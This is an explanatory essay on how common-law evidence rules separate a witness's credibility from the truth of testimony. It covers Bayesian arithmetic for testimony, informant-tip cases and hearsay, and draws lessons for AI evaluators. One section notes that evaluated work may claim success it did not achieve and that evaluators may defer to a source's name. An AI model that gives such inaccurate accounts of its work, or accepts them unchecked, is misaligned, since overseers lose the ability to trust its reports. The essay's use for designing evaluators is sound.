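# How the law of evidence separates what a witness says from whether the witness should be believed, and what AI evaluators can take from it

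## What a court asks about a piece of testimony

The law of evidence governs what a court may consider when it decides what happened, and for what purpose. Much of it deals with testimony, the statements that witnesses make under oath. A statement's content is what it asserts, and its source is the person who asserts it. How honest the source is doesn't settle whether the content is true, because a habitual liar sometimes tells the truth and a scrupulous person can be mistaken. Over several centuries, the common-law countries (England and the countries that inherited its legal tradition, such as the United States, Canada and Australia) have developed separate rules for content and source. US federal courts use a written code, the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975.

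### Who decides what

In a common-law trial, the parties gather and present the evidence. Each side calls and questions its own witnesses, and the other side then cross-examines them to test or undermine what they have said. The judge rules on admissibility, which is whether the factfinder may consider an item of evidence at all. The factfinder, who decides what happened, is the jury if there is one and otherwise the judge.

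Once the judge has admitted an item, the factfinder decides its weight, that is, how much it counts. Suppose a neighbour is ready to testify that she heard a quarrel through the wall, and the other side objects that the wall is thick. A judge will normally let her testify, but this does not mean the judge finds her reliable. The other side can raise the thickness of the wall in cross-examination, and the jury may well conclude that she could not have understood anything she heard. Lawyers say that an objection like this goes to weight, not admissibility.

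Sometimes the value of a piece of evidence depends on another fact that the parties dispute. The advisory committee's notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023) give the example of a spoken statement offered to prove that someone had notice of something. The statement doesn't prove notice unless that person heard it. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that the person heard it, and the jury decides whether that happened.

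### Relevance and unfair prejudice

The first test of admissibility is relevance, and Rule 401 sets a low bar for it. Evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and the fact matters to the outcome. The committee defended the low bar with a line from a treatise: "A brick is not a wall." One witness's testimony does not have to prove the case to be relevant. The committee also stressed that relevance exists only as a relation between an item of evidence and a point somebody is trying to prove. Its example was the purchase of a revolver shortly before a fatal shooting, which bears on a murder charge against the buyer but would not bear on a dispute over the buyer's property line.

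Under Rule 402, relevant evidence is admissible unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule excludes it. The most general ground for exclusion is Rule 403, which allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if a listed danger substantially outweighs its probative value, meaning its power to prove the point. The listed dangers are unfair prejudice, confusion of the issues, misleading the jury, delay, wasted time and needless repetition. A treatise chapter on the rule, *§ 9.05 Rule 403 "Balancing"*, divides them into two groups. The first three threaten the factfinder's ability to reason about the evidence, while the others only use up court time.

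The committee defined "unfair prejudice" as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", often an emotional one. Harm to one side's case isn't enough, because all good evidence hurts the side it points against. Evidence of a person's general character is the standard worry because it can lead a factfinder to judge the person instead of the facts. The committee quoted the California Law Revision Commission, which said such evidence lets a factfinder "reward the good man" and punish the bad one, whatever else the evidence shows about the event.

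The rule does not let a judge exclude testimony just because the judge disbelieves the witness. Federal appeals courts have generally told trial judges to weigh probative value as if the jury will believe the testimony, because the jury decides whether to believe it. The committee told judges to consider, before excluding evidence, whether instructing the jury on its proper use would be enough and whether the party could prove the same point by other means.

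### The burden of proof

The party who must prove a claim has the burden of proof, and how strong the admitted evidence must be depends on the kind of case. In most civil cases the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard American lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence and English lawyers call the balance of probabilities. For some civil claims American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence, which is a higher standard. In a criminal case the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. If the factfinder finds the evidence evenly balanced, the party with the burden loses.

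Evidence is sufficient if it meets the burden of proof. The committee chose the modest wording of Rule 401 partly to stop judges from confusing sufficiency with admissibility. How far one witness's word should move a factfinder towards the required standard is partly a question of probability, and the arithmetic needs separate treatment.

### Credible, persuasive, sufficient

*Garland v. Ming Dai* (2021), a U.S. Supreme Court immigration case, gives the clearest modern statement that whether a witness is credible and whether her testimony proves a fact are different questions. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for a unanimous court, illustrated the point with a car accident. A driver sues for damages and testifies in earnest that she thought the light was green when she entered the intersection, and that the defendant, coming along the cross street, ran a red one. The defendant later presents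 video footage and other witnesses, all showing that she ran the red light and he had the right of way. Gorsuch wrote that a factfinder might well not describe her as lacking credibility and yet find that the other evidence outweighed her testimony on the key fact.

We can separate five things in this story, starting with the content of what the driver said. "I thought the light was green" and "the light was green" are different assertions. The video refutes only the second, which is the one the lawsuit depends on. The driver is honest, because she believes what she is telling the court, but she is inaccurate, because she got the facts wrong.

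Her testimony is persuasive if it convinces the factfinder of the fact when weighed against everything else in the case. Without the video, the same testimony from the same driver might have persuaded the jury, though the actual color of the light would have been no different. Sufficiency depends on the burden of proof and on everything the law requires her to show. Even if there were no video and the jury believed everything she said about the light, she would still lose if she offered no evidence that the collision injured her or damaged her car.

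In the example, Gorsuch uses "credibility" mostly to mean honesty. He describes a witness who lacks it as lying or not "worthy of belief", a phrase he took from *Black's Law Dictionary*. That phrase covers more than lying, since a sincere witness with poor eyesight may not be worth believing about a distant face. If credibility includes both honesty and accuracy, then the driver is credible only in the sense of being honest.

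The example came from a messier dispute. Ming Dai, a Chinese national, applied for asylum in the United States. He testified that family-planning officials had forced his wife to have an abortion, and that police had broken his ribs and jailed him for ten days when he tried to stop them from taking her. He did not disclose that his wife and daughter had also travelled to the United States and then voluntarily returned to China. When an official confronted him about this and asked for the "real story", he said that his daughter had gone back for school, that his wife had gone back for her job and her elderly father, and that he had stayed because he had no job in China. An immigration judge, who belongs to the executive branch and finds the facts without a jury, refused him asylum, and the Board of Immigration Appeals agreed.

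The federal Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit then ruled for Dai. It had long followed its own rule that a reviewing court must treat an asylum applicant's testimony as credible and true unless the immigration authorities had explicitly found the applicant not credible. It saw no explicit finding that Dai was not credible, so it took his account of persecution as true and found him eligible for asylum.

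Under the Immigration and Nationality Act, an applicant who relies on testimony alone must satisfy the factfinder that the testimony is credible, that it is persuasive, and that it refers to specific facts sufficient to show that the applicant is a refugee. The Ninth Circuit had allowed credibility to settle all three, or in Gorsuch's phrase to "operate as a trump card", and the Supreme Court rejected that rule. Gorsuch applied the same reasoning to a companion case, in which Cesar Alcaraz-Enriquez's account of an old assault conflicted with a probation report written at the time of his conviction. Even if the Board treated his testimony as credible, the report could outweigh it.

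Gorsuch also noted that a factfinder may accept part of what a witness says and reject the rest. Under its own rule, the Ninth Circuit had been obliged to take Dai's helpful statements as true while setting aside the damaging ones he had also made. When the case went back, the Ninth Circuit's *Dai v. Garland* (2021) read the immigration authorities as having found his case unpersuasive, and held that a reasonable factfinder could take that view.

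One can draw less general law from this than the traffic light example suggests. Gorsuch conceded that credibility and persuasiveness are "closely bound concepts, sometimes treated interchangeably", and that courts need not draw the line between them in the same place in every legal context. The three separate tests come from one statute. An ordinary jury normally gives no reasons for its verdict, so nobody learns whether it thought a witness was dishonest, mistaken or outweighed by other evidence.

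Dai is also a poor example of the sincere but mistaken witness, because his hesitation and omissions bear on honesty. The Supreme Court recognised this, and gave as another reason for its decision that the Board might have found him not credible without using those words. The Act requires an immigration judge who finds an applicant not credible to say so explicitly, but Gorsuch named no matching duty for a finding that testimony fails to persuade. A factfinder who privately thinks an applicant is lying could therefore write "unpersuasive" without making the accusation. Review is a weak check on this, since a court that can discern the reasoning must uphold even a decision "of less than ideal clarity". The distinction between credibility and persuasiveness is still real, but it is much easier to apply to an invented driver than to a man whose story changed under questioning.

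### Four ways for testimony to go wrong

Evidence lawyers traditionally list four weak points between an event and a factfinder's belief about it: perception, memory, narration (or expression) and sincerity. The witness may have perceived the event badly, may have forgotten or rebuilt it since, may describe it in misleading words, or may be lying. The driver is again an example. She may have looked at the signal for the neighbouring lane. She may have seen a red light but, after months of going over the accident, remember a green one. She may have said "green" when she meant the turn arrow and not the main light. Or she may know that the light was red. The first three are failures of accuracy rather than honesty, and an oath does little about them, because a witness can sincerely swear to a false memory.

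A court can question a witness's perception, memory, narration and sincerity. The committee that drafted the Federal Rules counted only the first three as factors and thought sincerity merely an aspect of them, but listing it separately is more useful for deciding what to ask a witness. A question about the lighting at the scene tests perception, and a question about who is paying for the witness's lawyer tests sincerity. Cross-examination can test all four. This is the main reason for the hearsay rule, which restricts proving facts by the words of people who are not in court to answer questions.

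Canadian courts use "credibility" for a witness's honesty alone and "reliability" for accuracy, which depends on the witness's ability to observe, recall and recount events (perception, memory and narration). A credible witness may give unreliable evidence, but a court cannot rely on a witness's evidence about a point on which it finds the witness not credible. The statement may still be true, but the factfinder can no longer use the witness's word as a reason for thinking so. Even Canadian courts do not always use the terms this way. In the standard approach to reasonable doubt, named after the 1991 case *R. v. W.(D.)*, they read "credibility" as covering accuracy as well.

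In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Kruk* (2024), Justice Sheilah Martin described how a trial judge might find a witness "credible yet unreliable". The witness seems sincere but equivocates, pauses for a long time, or cannot supply much detail, so the judge infers that their memory is uncertain. Martin listed different factors for assessing honesty and accuracy. For honesty, judges consider whether the testimony is consistent with itself, with earlier statements and with accepted facts, whether the story is plausible, and whether the witness has a motive to invent it. They also consider demeanour, but with caution. For accuracy, they consider the conditions in which the witness observed the event, the level of detail, the time that has passed, and anything that may have tainted the memory since.

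These lists overlap more than their separate headings suggest. An inconsistency between two statements can result from a lie or a fading memory. Detail can come from good recall, but a prepared liar can supply it too. A judge can use the factors to find where testimony may be at fault, but can seldom tell from them what the fault is.

The trial of Christopher Kruk for sexual assault raised questions about both accuracy and honesty. The trial judge had concerns about the complainant's accuracy because she had been intoxicated, but he accepted her central assertion. He rejected important parts of Kruk's evidence and found inconsistencies between his testimony and what he had told the police. British Columbia's Court of Appeal overturned the conviction because it thought the judge had assumed, without evidence, what a woman could be mistaken about. The Supreme Court restored the conviction.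 Justice Martin reasoned that nobody can assess a witness without common-sense assumptions about how people perceive, remember and behave, and that appeal courts should not treat such an assumption as a legal error merely because it lacks its own proof.

She also warned that common sense may rest "on falsehoods or discriminatory beliefs". Justice Malcolm Rowe agreed with the result but wanted a stricter rule, under which an unreasonable generalisation about human behaviour would be an error of law that an appeal court can correct without deferring to the trial judge. He reasoned that watching the witness does not make a trial judge better placed than an appeal judge to know how people in general behave. His argument is good on this point, because watching a witness may help a judge assess that person but cannot show that the judge's generalisation is true.

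### Preferring one witness to another

When two witnesses contradict each other in a civil case, deciding which is more believable often settles the matter, because the claimant needs only to show that their account is more likely than not to be true. Deciding a criminal case that way is an error. Citing the burden of proof, Martin wrote in *Kruk* that testimony must never become a contest of credibility, and that a court cannot convict accused people simply because it disbelieves them. Rejecting a denial only removes it from the evidence, so the prosecution must still prove the charge with other evidence. If the factfinder does not know whom to believe, the accused is entitled to an acquittal.

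The Supreme Court of Canada returned to the subject two years later in *R. v. Berg* (2026). According to the official summary, a man and a woman who had met at a hotel gave opposite accounts of whether she had consented to sex, and the trial judge accepted hers and convicted him. Law360 Canada's case note *EVIDENCE* (2026) adds that the judge said he saw no reason to reject the man's testimony when he considered it in isolation.

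The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the conviction because the trial judge had weighed the man's account against all the evidence before rejecting it. The Court also warned that it is a mistake for a judge to reject an accused person's evidence simply because the judge accepts the complainant's. Proof is measured against a fixed standard, and the better of two accounts may still fail to meet it. This principle is easier to justify than to enforce, because "all the evidence" includes the complainant's testimony, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the judge weighed that testimony with the rest or let it decide the case alone. One judge in the court below had thought the conviction unsafe because the trial judge had not properly dealt with inconsistencies in the complainant's evidence.

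### The same question for an AI evaluator

An AI evaluator is an AI model that scores, compares or checks the work of people or other models. Developers use evaluators to grade test answers, choose the better of two responses, supply the scores that another model learns from in training, and review computer code before anyone relies on it. Like testimony, the work an evaluator reads has content and a source. Sometimes the work is labelled with its source, such as the name of the model or the profession of the person who wrote it. Often it also makes claims about itself, such as that the program passes its tests or that the author checked every figure. An evaluator can therefore make mistakes a trial lawyer would recognise. It may mark up a weak answer because of a respected name, take a confident report of success as proof of success, or prefer the better of two answers when both are false.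 Its developers have to decide what it may see of the source, what it may use that information for, and how much proof it needs before it accepts a claim.

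## How a source's reliability changes the weight of a claim

Suppose a security guard glimpses someone leaving a company storeroom at night. A hundred employees have keys and nothing else points to any one of them, so the chance that it was Ellis, one of the hundred, is 1%. A manager asks the guard whether it was Ellis, and the guard says yes.

How far this should move the manager depends on h, the chance that the guard says yes if it was Ellis, and f, the chance that the guard says yes if it was somebody else. Suppose h is 0.9 and f is 0.1. In a thousand cases like this one, Ellis would be at the door in ten, and the guard would say yes in nine of those. The guard would also wrongly say yes in 99 of the other 990. Only 9 of the 108 yeses are right, so the chance that it was Ellis is now about 8.3%.

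Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, gives the same answer in one step:

odds after the report = odds before the report × h/f

The fraction h/f is the likelihood ratio. Here it is 9, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into odds of 1 to 11. The guard is right nine times out of ten, and the guard's yes makes the claim about eight times as probable, but the claim is still probably false. If only two people had keys, the same yes would raise the probability from 50% to 90%.

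The psychologist David Schum spent years working out what this arithmetic implies for testimony. Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, treated the likelihood ratio as a natural measure of relevance under Rule 401, since evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 makes the fact neither more nor less probable. They also borrowed from signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer can tell two things apart from how ready the observer is to say yes. A friend of Ellis might say yes only 45% of the time when it was him and 5% of the time when it wasn't. This reluctant witness has half the guard's hit rate but the same likelihood ratio of 9. Bias for or against giving a piece of testimony is therefore different from lying, and a factfinder who knows which way a witness leans can allow for it.

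The number f covers every way a witness can wrongly say yes, whether the fault is in perception, memory, narration or sincerity. The weight of this one report is the same whichever fault is responsible.

### From the report to the fact in dispute

Whether Ellis was in the storeroom usually matters to a court only because it bears on whether he stole the money inside. The factfinder has to reason from the guard's testimony to Ellis's presence, and from his presence to the theft. Schum called this cascaded inference. He and Martin insisted on distinguishing the report of an event from the event itself, because confusing the two had spoiled much earlier work on witness credibility.

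Let a be the chance that Ellis was at the storeroom if he is the thief, and b the chance that he was there if he is innocent. If the guard's error rates don't depend on who the thief is, the likelihood ratio of the guard's yes on the question of theft is

[a(h − f) + f] / [b(h − f) + f]

Suppose a is 0.4 and b is 0.1, so that his presence, if certain, would have a ratio of 4. The guard's report of it has a ratio of only about 2.3. If presence were ten times rarer in both cases, with a at 0.04 and b at 0.01, certain presence would still have a ratio of 4, but the ratio for the guard's report would drop to about 1.2, because mistaken yeses would far outnumber correct ones. A witness therefore has to be more reliable for a report of a rare event to carry the same weight. Friedman (1992), in *Infinite Strands, Infinitesimally Thin*, credited Schum with the general point that cascaded inference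 needs the full probabilities at each stage, not just their ratios.

A witness's behaviour can also be evidence, apart from what the witness says. If the guard honestly answers "I couldn't tell", the answer provides no evidence. But Schum and Martin showed that if other evidence suggests the guard is covering for someone, the evasion can justify a bigger change of opinion than a plain answer would.

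### Second-hand reports and repeated ones

Suppose the guard is unavailable, and a colleague tells the manager that the guard said yes. The colleague has the same error rates as the guard, reporting a yes 90% of the time when the guard said yes and 10% of the time when the guard said no. Richard Friedman, a law professor, analyses such cases by tracing the routes that lead from an event to a report. If it was Ellis, the manager hears "yes" when both people got it right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or when both got it wrong and the errors cancelled (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so h is 0.82. If it was somebody else, the manager hears "yes" only when exactly one of them erred, so f is 0.18 (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1).

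The ratio drops from 9 to about 4.6, and the chance that it was Ellis from 8.3% to 4.4%. A third person in the chain would bring the ratio down to about 3.1. Second-hand evidence loses much of its weight this way but is seldom worthless. The example also assumes that the colleague did speak with the guard. Schum and Martin pointed out that a factfinder has to question this too, because the person in court may have invented what the absent person said.

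If two guards each saw the figure, each say it was Ellis, and make independent errors, their ratios multiply to 81 and the chance that it was Ellis rises to 45%. If the second guard is only repeating the first, the chance stays at 8.3%. Real cases often fall in between, as with witnesses who talked beforehand or AI models that tend to make the same mistakes. If two equally good, independent guards disagree, their answers cancel out. Schum and Kelly (1973), in *A Problem in Cascaded Inference*, worked out the combined ratios for several unreliable sources that agree or conflict.

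Even when the guards agree independently, their testimony can support the theft claim only up to a limit. With a at 0.4 and b at 0.1, that limit is a ratio of 4, which is what certainty about Ellis's presence would justify. The first guard's yes has a ratio of 2.3 and both together have about 3.7, so the second guard multiplies the ratio by only 1.6. A factfinder who gave the second guard full weight again would arrive at 5.4, which is above the limit.

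People do give too much weight to a second witness who repeats what the first said. Schum and Martin had 20 participants assess the evidence in a criminal case that included four pairs of witnesses who gave the same testimony and seemed about equally credible. When participants judged each piece of testimony as a whole, they gave the second witness in a pair nearly the same weight as the first, with slopes between 0.84 and 1.16 (a slope of 1 means equal weight). Participants also estimated the separate probabilities behind each judgement, and when the researchers combined these by formula, the slopes fell to between 0.17 and 0.66. When judging testimony as a whole, participants also sometimes treated contradictory testimony as worthless, or even as support.

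The sample was only twenty people, and estimates varied more from person to person in the step-by-step condition. Still, the participants evidently had the information they needed to notice the repetition but didn't use it when they judged the testimony as a whole. Schum and Martin thought it was the opposing lawyer's job to break down the other side's argument in front of the jury. They did not conclude that jurors should fill in tables of probabilities.

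### What a claim reveals about its source

So far we have treated the guard's error rates as known, but a factfinder usually has to estimate them, and the claim itself is part of the evidence for that estimate. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that the guard is reliable, with the error rates above, and a 0.2 chance that the guard says yes 90% of the time whatever the truth.

With a prior of 1%, a reliable guard would name Ellis only 10.8% of the time, and most of those answers would be mistakes. An unreliable guard would name him 90% of the time. Weighting these by the initial chances that the guard is reliable (0.8) or unreliable (0.2) gives 0.086 and 0.18, so after the guard names Ellis, the chance that the guard is reliable falls from 0.8 to about 0.32. If only two people had keys, a reliable guard would name Ellis half the time, and the chance would fall only to about 0.69. The same answer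 lowers the chance that the guard is reliable much more when the claim is improbable to begin with.

The manager should also believe the claim less than before. Allowing for the possibility that the guard is unreliable raises the overall f to 0.26 and leaves h at 0.9, so the chance that it was Ellis drops from 8.3% to about 3.4%. If a clear recording later shows that it was Ellis, the chance that the guard is reliable returns to 0.8. If the recording shows someone else, that chance falls only from 0.32 to 0.31, because the manager already thought the claim was probably false.

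A factfinder can therefore assess the source and the claim in separate steps, in either order, as long as each piece of information counts once. But the two assessments are not independent, and it is easy to count the same information twice. A manager who takes 0.32 as a fresh starting estimate of the guard's reliability and then reconsiders the same yes will get 1.4% instead of 3.4%, because this uses the improbability of the claim twice. Judges risk the same mistake when they treat a story's plausibility as a sign of the witness's honesty, as *Kruk* allows, and then discount the story again because the witness seems dishonest.

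### When the source stops mattering

Sometimes a factfinder can check a claim without relying on whoever made it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) explains when this makes the source irrelevant. A famous geologist and a teenager with a long arrest record each make a surprising assertion about rocks, and a listener sensibly believes the geologist much more. Then both give full technical arguments that are equally good, with references that check out. If the listener can follow the arguments, most of the geologist's advantage disappears. But when one speaker gives a good argument and the other a bad one, learning that they have the same credentials does little to make their claims equally believable.

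Yudkowsky's explanation is that the truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and good arguments convince experts. An expert's opinion is then evidence only because it suggests that a good argument exists. Once the listener has the argument, the opinion adds nothing:

P(claim true | argument and expert's opinion) = P(claim true | argument)

Statisticians say that the argument "screens off" the opinion.

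The storeroom example shows how strict this condition is. Suppose the guard never saw the corridor and named Ellis after watching a camera recording. A manager who watches the same recording and can interpret it equally well learns nothing more from the guard's answer, even if the picture is blurred and leaves the manager unsure.

Now suppose the guard saw the figure in person while the camera was running. The guard's yes is then a second observation, so the recording does not screen it off, and its ratio stays at 9 whatever the recording shows. If a sharp recording has already brought the chance to 99%, the guard's yes raises it to 99.9%, a difference the manager can ignore. If a blurred recording has brought it to only 17%, the guard's yes raises it to about 65%.

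Yudkowsky himself named several cases where screening off fails. A listener who can't follow an argument still depends on the speaker. An expert is more likely than an amateur to know of contrary evidence that the argument omits. Judging a step may also take an intuition that comes only with decades of practice. He therefore accepted that authority still carries a little weight even when the arguments are known. A reader replied in 2024 that this understated the danger, because listeners overrate their ability to check an argument, and a partial check can easily miss the one flaw that ruins it.

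Testimony such as a guard's "It was Ellis" contains no argument to inspect, so a factfinder can check it only against other evidence. That evidence must be free of the guard's influence. If the guard chose which recording to hand over, the check still depends on the guard's honesty.

### Two tests for an informant's tip

American courts have tried two ways of combining these questions in search warrant law. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires probable cause for a warrant, and a magistrate (a judicial officer independent of the police) decides whether the police have shown it. The police often rely on an informant whom the magistrate never meets. The magistrate may use this second-hand information because probable cause requires much less proof than a trial does.

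In *Aguilar v. Texas* (1964), officers swore that they had "received reliable information from a credible person" about heroin in a house. The Supreme Court found this inadequate. It required police to give some of the circumstances behind the informant's conclusion, which later courts called the basis of knowledge, and some reason to think the informant credible or the information reliable, which they called veracity.

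In *Spinelli v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court applied both requirements strictly. The FBI had watched William Spinelli visit an apartment with two telephones, and a "confidential reliable informant" had told agents that Spinelli was using those two numbers to take bets. The agents did not explain why they considered the informant reliable or how the informant knew about the betting. Justice John Harlan wrote for the majority that a report with so little detail could have come from "an offhand remark heard at a neighborhood bar".

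Harlan also let the police show basis of knowledge through a tip so detailed that the informant must have had good access to the facts. His benchmark was *Draper v. United States* (1959), in which an informant described the clothes a man would be wearing when he got off a train with heroin. Police could also make up for a weak tip by confirming parts of it, if the tip and the confirmation together were as trustworthy as a tip that met both requirements on its own.

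The best argument for requiring both is in Justice Byron White's separate opinion. Earlier cases had held that a magistrate may not issue a warrant on an honest and experienced officer's bare assertion that a building contains contraband, because the officer might be repeating something heard from a stranger. White reasoned that it would be odd to accept the same bare assertion from an honest informant. An honest informant can still repeat a false rumour that he sincerely believes. Justice Hugo Black dissented, complaining that the Court was turning a warrant application into something close to a full trial.

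Fourteen years later, the U.S. Supreme Court abandoned the two-part test in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). An anonymous letter writer had told police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, that Lance and Sue Gates lived by selling drugs. The writer said that Sue would drive their car to Florida and that Lance would fly down a few days later and drive it back loaded with drugs. Police confirmed that he flew to Florida, spent the night in a motel room registered to Susan Gates, and set off north the next morning with a woman in a car bearing his licence plate. A judge issued a warrant, and the police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car. The Illinois courts suppressed the evidence because nothing showed that the letter writer was honest or how the writer knew about the Gateses' dealings.

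The Supreme Court reversed. It agreed that veracity and basis of knowledge are both "highly relevant", but held that a magistrate should weigh them together with everything else, so that strength on one can make up for weakness on the other. For example, an informant with an unusually good record need not always explain how he knows something, and a doubtful informant's tip deserves more weight if he describes in detail something he saw himself.

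The majority also had practical reasons. Police write warrant applications in a hurry, many magistrates are not lawyers, and ordinary people seldom explain how they know what they know. Anonymous tips could rarely pass the old test. The test had also produced results that are hard to defend. In one Texas case the Court cited, a robbery suspect confessed, handed over $800 of the stolen cash and told police that the gun was in the other suspect's apartment. A court invalidated the warrant because the application did not adequately explain how the suspect who confessed knew where the gun was.

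Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *Gates*, wanted some assurance that an honest or credible person had obtained the information in a reliable way. He thought words such as "practical" and "common sense" were cover for an overly permissive attitude to the police. Rayner objected, in the paper *Illinois v Gates* (1983), that courts would now find probable cause on evidence they had previously thought inadequate.

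A simple calculation supports part of each position. Suppose a tip is sure to be correct if the informant is both honest and well placed to know, and is otherwise a coin toss. Suppose also that honesty and knowledge are independent. If the informant has a 0.7 chance of each, the tip has a likelihood ratio of about 2.9. If the informant is certainly honest but has only a 0.5 chance of knowing, the ratio is 3, so honesty makes up for weaker knowledge, as *Gates* allows. But if a certainly honest informant has only a 0.1 chance of knowing, the ratio falls to 1.2. With no chance of knowing, the ratio is 1 and the tip is no evidence either way, so White was right that honesty can't make up for an informant's not knowing.

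The confirmed details in *Gates* may not have made the rest of the tip more believable. The majority reasoned that an informant who is right about some things is probably right about others, and cited White's opinion in *Spinelli* for it. But White was describing an argument that he doubted. He wrote that an informant who correctly describes Apartment 201 is hardly more believable about gambling equipment in Apartment 607.

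How much confirmation helps depends on how easily an unreliable informant could have got the details right. Suppose an informant has a 0.5 chance of being reliable. If a reliable informant would get a prediction right 90% of the time and an unreliable one 30% of the time, one success raises the chance to 0.75 and a second, independent success raises it to 0.9. If both kinds of informant were equally likely to get the prediction right, the chance would stay at 0.5. The Supreme Court drew much the same distinction when it stressed that the letter predicted travel plans that outsiders would not easily guess. It conceded that a talkative neighbour or a travel agent might also have known them, and such a person could be right about the trip and wrong about the drugs. The letter also wrongly said that Sue Gates would fly home, but the majority answered that probable cause does not require an infallible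 informant.

*Gates* is closer to the arithmetic, but a magistrate who weighs everything together can more easily overlook a missing basis of knowledge, and a reviewing court that defers to the magistrate may not catch it. The old test made the police address both questions in writing. The minimum each test requires differs less than the dispute suggests, because *Gates* kept the rule that an officer's bare assertion is never enough. State courts may still require more under their own constitutions, and in *State v. Chaplin* (2012) Vermont's Supreme Court declined, on state-law grounds, to follow *Gates*.

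## Hearsay: when an absent person's words may prove what they say

A magistrate may issue a search warrant on the word of an informant who never comes to court. At trial the prosecution usually has to call the informant as a witness, because the hearsay rule restricts the use of an absent person's words to prove that what they said is true. Whether a statement is hearsay depends on what a party wants it to prove, so the same statement can be hearsay for one purpose and ordinary evidence for another.

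### The definition, step by step

Federal Rule of Evidence 801 defines hearsay as a statement that the declarant (the person who made it) "does not make while testifying at the current trial or hearing" and that a party offers "to prove the truth of the matter asserted". A statement is a person's spoken or written assertion, or conduct intended as one. Only a person can be a declarant, so a machine's output falls outside the definition, though it raises separate problems.

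Suppose the guard who said "It was Ellis" doesn't come to court, and a colleague is ready to repeat those words to the jury.

The judge first looks for a statement, which can be words, such as "It was Ellis", or a gesture, such as pointing at a suspect in a line-up. Conduct that nobody meant as a message doesn't count. Suppose a mechanic inspects a car's brakes and then drives her children home in it, and a party offers this to prove that the brakes were sound. The evidence isn't hearsay because she asserted nothing, although it is only as good as her inspection. In notes included in the United States Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), the committee that drafted the Federal Rules conceded that nobody tests such a person's perception or memory, but it thought the danger small because people who aren't trying to communicate have little reason to lie. If it is unclear whether someone intended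 an assertion, the party who claims they did has to show it.

The judge then asks what the statement is supposed to prove. If the colleague repeats "It was Ellis" to prove that Ellis was in the storeroom, the statement is hearsay. It is not hearsay if a party offers it to explain why the manager changed the locks the next morning, or to show that the guard was awake at two o'clock.

These uses differ in whether the inference needs the guard to be right. We can test this by supposing that the guard was wrong. If the figure was somebody else, the words prove nothing about where Ellis was, but they still explain the new locks and show that the guard was awake. For those purposes the jury needs to know only that the guard spoke, and the colleague who heard the guard is in court to answer questions about that.

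### Hard cases

The example of the new locks involves words offered for their effect on a listener. The committee's own example comes from a dispute between General Motors and a dealer whose franchise it had cancelled. The dealer contended that it lost the franchise for refusing to finance sales through an affiliated finance company. To rebut this, General Motors offered letters of complaint from customers as its reason. The letters support that explanation whether or not the complaints were justified, because a company can act on a false complaint. A jury may still treat them as proof that the dealer cheated people, and the judge has to consider whether an instruction is enough to prevent that.

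Other words, which lawyers call verbal acts, have legal consequences because someone speaks them. "I accept your offer" can complete a contract, and "Pay me or I'll burn down your shop" may be the threat that a prosecutor has to prove. A witness who heard these words may repeat them in court, because the issue is whether someone said them.

Words can also prove something about the speaker that has nothing to do with their meaning. LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests for language models, has a hearsay example in which a person's words prove only that the person knew English. "The bank closes at six" would prove this even if the bank closes at five. Even "I speak English" isn't hearsay if the speaker said it in English and the party relies on the language used. But "Je parle anglais" is evidence that the speaker knows English only if the speaker is telling the truth, so it is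 hearsay when a party offers it to prove that.

In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), Justice Elena Kagan of the U.S. Supreme Court described a more dangerous case, *Tennessee v. Street* (1985). Street, on trial for murder, claimed that the sheriff had read him an accomplice's confession and forced him to repeat it. The prosecution then presented the accomplice's confession to show the jury how much it differed from Street's. The differences undermined Street's claim even if the accomplice's confession was entirely false. But the jury had also heard the accomplice's account of the murder, so the trial judge had to tell it not to consider whether that account was true.

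The federal definition of hearsay covers what a speaker asserts but not what the speaker takes for granted, so it sometimes gives a different answer from supposing that the speaker was wrong. If police answer a suspected bookmaker's telephone and a caller says, "Ten dollars on the grey in the third race," the prosecution might offer the call to prove that someone at that number takes bets. The caller never asserted this, so the call is not hearsay under the committee's approach. But it is good evidence only if the caller is right about whose number it is, and nobody can cross-examine the caller about that.

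The definition of hearsay consists of separate conditions, so a computer can apply part of it mechanically. In *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) had language models identify the parts of each example: whether the statement was made out of court, what it asserted, which legal issue it concerned, and whether it served to prove the truth of the assertion. A separate logic program then classified the statement as hearsay if all the conditions held. They tested eleven models on hearsay and on two unrelated tasks from science and medicine. The method did better in all three areas than showing the models a few worked examples, and adding the logic program improved results over the structured questions alone. But the language model still has to make the hardest judgment, whether the statement is there to prove its own truth, and if it gets that wrong, the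 program applies the rule to the wrong answer.

Rule 801(d) classifies some statements as "not hearsay" even though they fit the definition. They include certain earlier statements by a witness who now testifies, a category that a U.S. Supreme Court order (2026) widened, effective 1 December 2026. They also include a party's own words when the other side offers them as evidence, since a party has little ground to object that it could not cross-examine itself.

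### Why the rule depends on cross-examination

The guard's yes is still relevant when someone else reports it. In the earlier calculation, it kept much of its weight after coming through an equally fallible colleague. But that calculation assumed that the manager knew the guard's error rates, and a jury that never meets the guard has little to estimate them from. The jury can't learn from the guard how dark the corridor was, how well the guard knew Ellis, or whether the two had quarrelled.

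Common-law courts want witnesses to testify under oath, in front of the factfinder and subject to cross-examination. The committee thought the oath was perhaps less effective than before. Modern justifications of the hearsay rule focus on cross-examination, though the committee described the idea that cross-examination exposes mistakes as a "belief, or perhaps hope".

The committee also recognised that some hearsay is better evidence than much of what witnesses say in court, and that a court must often choose between imperfect evidence and none. It decided against admitting all hearsay because it wanted some particular reason for trusting an absent person before a jury relied on that person's word. It also considered letting judges weigh each item of hearsay in the circumstances of the case, but thought this would give judges too much discretion and make their rulings hard to predict. This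 approach would also have let judges exclude evidence simply because they disbelieved it.

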